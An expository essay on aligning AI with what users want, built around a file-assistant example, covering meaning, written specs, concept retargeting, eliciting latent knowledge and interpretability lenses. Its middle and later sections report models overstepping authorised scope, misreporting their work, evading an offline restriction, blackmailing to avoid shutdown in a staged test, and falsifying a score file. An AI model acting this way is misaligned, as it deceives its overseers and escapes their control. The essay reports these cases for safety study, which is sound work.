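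A chat transcript is mostly evidence of the second ability, since a good answer is one that the reader accepts. An agent's actions are better evidence of the first. A reply added after GPT-4 appeared gives the example of a robot that hears "could you please pass the butter?" and passes the butter on the table, not some other butter further away. Similarly, a file assistant that opens the right document when its user mentions "the one with all the comments" has connected her phrase to a file on the disk. These actions are good evidence of grounding for butter and documents, because anyone can check the result without relying on what the AI says. They are much weaker evidence of grounding for "what she would want if she had thought about it", because there is no object to check.

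### Intending to mean something

Philosophers and linguists ask instead whether the words of a model that learned only from text mean anything. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, separates this from whether the models have minds or consciousness. He asks whether they produce sentences mechanically, like a parrot or a printer, or are genuinely conversing with us.

In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, the linguist Emily Bender (2021) argues that people are too easily persuaded that they are conversing, because they quickly make sense of any language they meet and imagine a mind behind it. She thinks artificial agents have at most a limited capacity for communicative intent, which is a speaker's purpose in saying something, and that some language systems have none. A user who types "clear out the old drafts" is trying to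 get something done, and a listener who understands her works out what. If a system has no such purposes of its own, the reader supplies the meaning of its fluent reply, as with Harnad's symbol systems.

The best argument on the other side comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history as well as on what is in the speaker's head. You can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because your use of the name connects through a chain of other speakers to people who met him. A model that has learned from human writing seems to be connected to him in the same way. Externalists who denied that machines can refer to things were usually thinking of programs with replies written by people, and they have seldom explained why a model trained on human text would lack this connection.

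David Kaplan's work suggests one explanation, which is that a speaker joins the chain by intending to repeat a word as others have used it. If that is right, a model without intentions can't join. So both arguments raise the question of whether a language model can intend to use a word the way people do. Checking whether a model's answers are correct can't test either Kaplan's condition or Bender's.

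The issue would matter in practice for the file assistant if the phrase's use changed. Say the user and her colleague start calling a new document "the March draft". Someone who intends to use the phrase as they do will notice the change and either switch or ask. A system that has only learned which file usually goes with the phrase may keep protecting the old file and delete the new one. Designers can test for this difference without deciding whether the assistant has intentions in the philosophers' sense.

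### Putting the wants in writing

AI developers now state much of what they want in words. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, each describing in ordinary English how the company wants its models to behave. A developer can show the model some of this text before it answers, or use the text during training to write examples and grade answers. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a version of the training approach called constitutional AI, in which a model's own judgements, based on written principles, replace some of the human ratings.

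People can read, dispute and amend a written rule, which is hard to do with a million thumbs-up ratings. A rule can also cover cases that nobody listed. "Don't delete anything she would want back" applies to the March draft even if no training example involved a colleague's comments. But the rule works only if the model interprets "would want back" the way the rule's writers did.

There is some evidence that a description can shape behaviour beyond the examples that go with it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, refers to an experiment with a deliberately flawed model. Researchers trained a language model on synthetic documents about a "reward model sycophant", an AI that tries to please reward models. They then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents, and it developed the others without further training.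 This resembles Steiner's Roman, who needs only a few gestures once he has the concept. The essay proposes doing the same with good traits, by teaching a model clearly what an aligned model is and then training the traits that are easiest to check. So far the effect has been demonstrated with a bad character, which also suggests that a model could pick up unwanted traits from descriptions that nobody meant as instructions.

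The same essay describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". It adds that a person reading the transcript can recognise the failures researchers have found so far, but that later ones may be harder to spot.

### Staying within scope

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, meaning that it would continue a task without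 asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy" about tasks that ran into difficulty. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, and the file assistant faces it too. Asking about every file would save its user little work, but if it never asks, she may lose the March draft. A written rule such as "ask before deleting anything important" doesn't remove the trade-off, because the assistant still has to judge what is important to her.

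Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra bear more directly on whether a model that understands a written limit will respect it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software that the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models had ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test, which used difficult or impossible tasks. Because the two tests used different tasks, their results suggest that a model's good record in one kind of work is weak evidence that it will keep to its limits in another.

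In some of AISI's runs, the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, but the model kept attacking simulated targets. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and they caused no real harm. AISI noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

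OpenAI uses monitoring as well as written limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around the restriction and queried a public chatbot. A monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

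It is hard to write a clearer limit than "anything not listed is outside the authorised environment". When a model reads that and then reasons that nobody has explicitly forbidden an unlisted action, it may have misread the sentence or understood it and found a reason to continue. Better wording might fix a misreading, but if the model understood the limit, its developers would have to change what it is trying to do.

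## Attaching the AI's motivation to a concept it has already learned

Unlike the keystroke plan, which starts with what a person types, two other proposals rely on the AI having already learned a concept close to what people want. The designers find the pattern for that concept inside the AI, then alter the AI so that the pattern drives its behavior.

### A sudden enthusiasm for the moon

Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, asks you to imagine that you are at an impressionable age and the person you admire most tells you how much they love the moon. You become a passionate fan of the moon too. You spend more time looking at it, you might collect moon-themed trading cards, and you would strongly oppose a supervillain's plan to blow it up, all without anyone having to teach you each of these responses separately.

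Byrnes explains this with a simple picture of the brain. One part, roughly the cortex, produces thoughts. Another part, roughly the basal ganglia, gives each thought a value, which psychologists call its valence. He suggests treating the valence of a thought as a weighted average over the concepts in it:

V(thought) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the valence of concept i and wᵢ is its share of the thought. If "moon" and "poster on the wall" both start at 0 and each makes up half of the thought of a moon poster, raising "moon" to 10 raises the whole thought to 5. The value of "poster" hasn't changed.

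He would do the same to an AI that learns and plans in roughly the way a brain does, using the concept "human flourishing". The plan has five steps:

1. Train the AI until it understands the phrase, but stop before it is able and willing to undermine its designers.
2. Show it videos in which people say "human flourishing", and record which patterns become active.
3. Study when else those patterns are active and what they connect to, to confirm that they stand for the right concept.
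4. Edit the value function to give the concept a very high valence, and let all other valences fall towards zero.
5. Let activities that promote flourishing regain some value of their own. (An AI that placed no value on recharging its battery could in principle work out each time that recharging serves people, but Byrnes doubts that a real system could plan everything this way.)

Byrnes argues that the AI would use its current values to judge a plan to make itself believe that everyone is flourishing, because such a plan is also a thought. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't rewire their brain to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it. Likewise, a file assistant that values its user having what she wants would have little reason to write "thanks" into its own input.

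The averaging formula causes trouble for wants, though, because the thought of deleting a draft the user wants contains her want just as much as the thought of keeping it does. Byrnes faces a similar problem with the supervillain, since the thought of blowing up the moon also contains the moon. He suggests that the brain represents this in two steps, first with the moon present and then with it absent, and gives the loss a negative valence, but he is unsure of the details. A want doesn't disappear when someone frustrates it, so the designers would need a pattern for the want being satisfied, which depends on the state of the folder as well as on the user. Byrnes thinks the plan works only with a concept the AI treats as a single unit, so they would also have to hope that the assistant has such a concept for a satisfied want.

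He also explains why he chose "human flourishing" over two alternatives. One is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes associates this phrase mostly with philosophical blog posts and has no idea what it would look like in practice, so he doesn't expect an AI to recognise it either. The other is "I am being corrigible and helpful". Designers can show an AI videos of people flourishing, but to find the pattern for this concept they would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and it might behave the same way for ulterior motives.

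Byrnes says he has no strong reason to believe that the plan would lead to a good future, or that it wouldn't. The AI might prevent people from altering themselves with technology, because altered people would poorly match its idea of a human. As it learns more, the associations that make up "human flourishing" may stop going together, and its designers would have no control over which ones it keeps valuing. It might also come to pursue the useful activities from step 5 for their own sake. He hopes it would always value them less than flourishing itself, since they get their value from it.

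Byrnes also accepts that the pattern from step 2 might stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing", or for a video of someone saying them. Step 3 is supposed to catch this, so the plan's success depends heavily on a step that he describes only in outline.

### Giving the planner a new goal

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a more direct edit, called retargeting the search. It requires the AI to have a concept for the designers' chosen target, which is more likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Training must also have produced a general-purpose planner that can search for ways to achieve many different goals. With good enough interpretability tools, the designers would find both and make the concept the planner's goal. If the file assistant's planner is searching for ways to free up disk space, they would replace that goal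 with the pattern that represents the user having what she wants.

If this works, it eliminates the inner alignment problem, the risk that an AI ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The designers set the goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it, but they still have to choose it well. Wentworth expects that they would have to write it in terms of several of the AI's concepts and retarget the planner repeatedly during training, to keep a half-formed planner with the wrong goal from becoming dangerous. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

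In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic doubted that capable AIs would contain such a planner. An AI that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans or a million, so most of the work goes into choosing which plans to consider. Suppose the file assistant has learned to propose deleting whatever is large and old. If all ten of its plans delete the March draft, even a planner with the right goal will delete it.

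Wentworth answered that there are general ways to come up with good proposals. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit roughly shows which way to go, wherever the exit is. People also take on many different goals. Within a couple of years, someone he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth thought someone with the right tools could retarget a human, though the result would pursue its goal far more single-mindedly than people do.

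The critic had assumed that a planner with one permanent goal would develop habits specific to that goal. Wentworth had in mind a planner that also sets itself smaller goals, such as finding duplicate files before tidying a folder. The designers would replace only the overall goal and let the planner choose the smaller ones. The critic accepted that an AI could work this way but still expected real systems to depend more on skills tuned to their training. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with highly specialised judgements about which positions win, which would be useless for a different goal. This commenter thought retargeted AIs would lose out to AIs that kept their original goals. A third participant replied that designers with such good tools could probably retarget all the AIs that mattered, and that these would work well enough even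 if they were less efficient.

Today's language model agents support Wentworth to some extent, since they accept a wide range of tasks described in English. But this doesn't show that they contain a separate planner with a goal that someone could replace. The method also needs far better tools than some of its rivals. The first critic pointed out that in a debate between two AIs, it would be useful for one to report that the other seems to be thinking about pathogens, even if nobody understood much else about the other AI, but such partial knowledge isn't enough to retarget a planner.

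### The papier-mâché tree

Suppose the designers have the tools to find the concept that best predicts what people call a tree. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (leogao, 2023) argues that this would be the wrong concept to aim at. People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. An AI that predicts people has a strong reason to model this procedure, including its mistakes. It has much less reason to form a concept of what is "actually" a tree, because that is less useful for predicting how people will respond to the fake. If the designers point the planner at the concept that predicts what people call a tree, the planner may produce convincing fakes.

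The same thing can happen when training on the user's approvals produces a model of which key she will press. Retargeting was supposed to avoid the problem by using a concept the AI already had, but that concept can contain the same mistakes. According to leogao, asking in English for "the actual tree" doesn't solve it, since the AI still has to connect the phrase to one of its concepts.

The better concept is also hard to define. One possible definition is whatever people would call a tree after studying biology for as long as they liked, but they might never settle on an answer, or they might settle on a wrong one.

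One commenter suggested that the foolable concept could be good enough for a modest purpose, such as getting an honest AI to help build its successor, provided nobody optimises for it very hard. leogao found this plausible and said the argument was about extremely capable systems. The commenter also asked whether human societies might drift from their ideals too. leogao answered that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others. The worry, leogao added, was about a system that fills the universe with pictures of smiling people, not about gradual change.

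Another commenter thought the objection applied mainly to models that learn from text. They argued that an AI that acts in the world and gets approval for cutting down the right tree would have to learn what people's words correspond to. leogao replied that this AI could also cut down the tree, put up a papier-mâché copy and win the person's approval.

That reply is right about approval, but an AI also has to predict events that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A papier-mâché tree goes soft in the rain and produces no acorns, so a system that predicts what a camera will record can predict better if it distinguishes real trees from fakes. leogao accepts that the right concept might be useful to the AI for prediction, or easy to derive from concepts that are, and says much of the remaining hope lies there. But leogao expects this to become less likely as AIs become more capable and describe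 the world in stranger terms.

For the file assistant, the objection is weak when applied to facts about files and strong when applied to what the user wants. Whether the March draft still exists affects what happens when any program tries to open it, so the assistant probably represents that fact separately from what the user believes. Whether she wanted the draft kept affects mostly her own behaviour, but that includes more than her immediate reaction. If she thanks the assistant today and spends an hour next week searching for the comments, an assistant that predicts only her thanks will fail to predict the search. If training covers only the day of the job, representing what she wanted loses this advantage over predicting her thanks.

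### Two reporters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answers. In the standard setup, one network predicts what a camera will record. A second network, the reporter, reads the first one's internal activity and answers questions about what is happening. The designers train the reporter on questions people can answer.

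Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person looking at the same pictures would believe, and reports that. Both can fit people's answers, though the simulator fits better when those answers contain predictable mistakes. The two may differ on questions the designers can't answer, which are the questions they want to use the reporter for.

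Suppose the file assistant's reporter has to answer "Does the folder still contain every file the user wanted?" In training, she checks each folder and answers from what she can see. She sees the March draft, and both reporters answer yes. Later, the assistant damages the comments in a way the folder view doesn't show. The translator reports the damage, but the simulator says everything is fine.

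leogao discusses an argument by Collin Burns that "just tell us the truth" may be a simple thing to ask for, at least in one sense. The argument uses a list of correct answers to questions that no human can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A human simulator would fail on this list, so it would help to identify the translator. If the designers had narrowed the candidates to a million reporters, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could single out the right one. The list would therefore be a short description of the translator, although nobody can write it yet.

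leogao replies that a short description can hide an enormous amount of computation. A hard maths problem may take one line to state and a thousand pages to solve. A translator that is short to describe could still be a very large and complicated network, and training might never find it. leogao compares this to a person in a room with a computer that predicts the camera's pictures by simulating every molecule. Even if she knows that you want the truth about the tree, she still has to find the tree among the molecules. If no training question required this work, the reporter may never have learned to do it.

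Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result concerns behaviour in training, so it leaves open whether the two reporters can be told apart by looking inside them. The designers could check whether the reporter's answer about the draft depends on the assistant's information about the disk or on its prediction of what the user will see. They would need to find the internal pattern for each and change one at a time.

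### Reading and swapping concepts

Researchers can already do something like this with simple concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the final version of the list determines which word comes next. The researchers measured how a small change to the list at a given layer affects the final list at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

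J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying a list by J_ℓ and converting the result into words gives a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few of these patterns can account for.

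They gave Anthropic's Claude models the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over many trials, the results were more mixed:

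| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the intended answer came first |
| --- | --- |
| Unspoken step in a two-step question, Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same, Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same, Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| One item across 16 kinds of question | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | 53% |

Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worked poorly.

A further experiment shows a risk in finding a concept by comparing examples. Gurnee and colleagues built a pattern for each unspoken step by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the steps. They then split each pattern into the part within the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it produced the new answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when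 the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space. So a pattern can be an excellent sign that a concept is present even though most of it has little effect on the model's reasoning. If designers attached a planner to the wrong part of the pattern, they might change very little even though they had found the concept.

The concept may also affect some activities and not others. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, an edit to the file assistant might change what it says about the March draft without changing whether it deletes the draft. The J-space can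 affect choices as well as words, though. In a simple game, swapping the patterns for repeating and switching changed which option the model chose.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's most active J-space patterns. The model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

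The lens can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its answers. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model normally never blackmailed the executive in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns related to being tested. In another case, Opus 4.6 edited a score file to make a system look better than it was, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

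These results bear on ELK, but they don't solve it. The word "manipulation" might reflect the model's own assessment of what it is doing, or its prediction of how a person would describe the scene. The blackmail case is stronger evidence, because suppressing the patterns changed the model's behaviour. The lens is also designed to find things the model is disposed to say, so it may miss knowledge about the disk that the model would never put into words. People most need a reporter for that kind of knowledge.

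Gurnee and colleagues discuss several other limits of the lens. It has patterns only for single words or pieces of words, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. It shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. From a readout of "draft", "wants" and "delete", the designers couldn't tell whether the user wants the draft deleted or the assistant wants to delete it. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. They don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space.

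The researchers also trained the model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. On a test of deception, suppressing ethics-related patterns raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement. This is some evidence that developers can make a concept influence a model's choices without finding and rewiring it by hand. It doesn't establish that the model now aims at honesty, or that the effect would survive a strong incentive to deceive.

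Researchers can also strengthen a concept by "steering", which means adding more of the concept's pattern to the model's activity. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that, even in idealised settings, steering an internal feature that usually responded to only one concept often affected many concepts. Designers who strengthened "she wants this kept" might therefore also change how the assistant treats secrecy, or how readily it agrees with her.

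### Testing a candidate concept

Suppose the designers have a pattern that seems to mean "she has what she wants". They can start by listing the stand-ins that it might be tracking instead, and then construct cases in which these give different answers. Four cases are enough to separate her wants from what she says and what she believes:

| Case | Has what she wants | Says she is satisfied | Believes she has what she wants |
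| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The draft is safe and she says nothing | yes | no | yes |
| The draft is gone, she hasn't noticed, and she says thanks | no | yes | yes |
| The draft is safe, but an error message says it is lost and she complains | yes | no | no |
| The draft is gone, she knows, and she says thanks out of politeness | no | yes | no |

A pattern active only in the first and third cases is a good candidate. One active in the second and fourth tracks what she says. The designers should add scenes from films and novels in which a character says "I have everything I want", to rule out a pattern that tracks a person saying the words, which is Byrnes's stand-in.

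The examples must also vary in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. If every satisfied user in the data is writing in a chat window and every dissatisfied one is writing an email, a detector can succeed by recognising emails. To prevent this, *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 17 concepts, requires the examples of each concept to come from at least three kinds of source. It makes an exception for deference, because there is only one sizable English dataset for it. Varied examples of one woman's wishes about her files will probably be much harder to find than varied examples of deference.

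The designers should next test how the pattern responds when things that usually occur together no longer do. For instance, the assistant might gain the ability to merge several drafts into one document, so that the March draft is neither kept nor deleted in the old sense. The designers can ask the user what she thinks of the result and compare her answer with the pattern's response. If she doesn't know, a strong response either way is a warning sign. They should repeat these tests after every round of training, because the concept may have changed. *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggests something similar for the theory of natural latents: a fixed set of example concepts, from ones that map easily onto physics to very fuzzy ones, for testing each new piece of the theory, much as programmers rerun the same small tests whenever they change their code.

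A pattern can pass all of this and still fail when a planner searches for whatever activates it most. Suppose the real value of the assistant's plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pattern's score for a plan is its real value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. But one plan in 10,000 fools the pattern. It gets a score of 8, although its real value is −3. The assistant always picks the plan with the highest score:

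| Plans the assistant considers | Average score of its choice | Average real value | Chance that it picks a plan that fools the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | −3.0 | over 99.9% |

Going from ten plans to 1,000 improves the results on average, so designers who tested only that far might conclude that more searching is safe. They should search at least as hard in testing as the assistant will in use, and examine the highest-scoring plans individually without relying on the pattern or the assistant's summary. For the March draft, they can open the file and look for the comments. If they have no such way to check a plan's results, they are in the same position as the person looking at leogao's fake tree.
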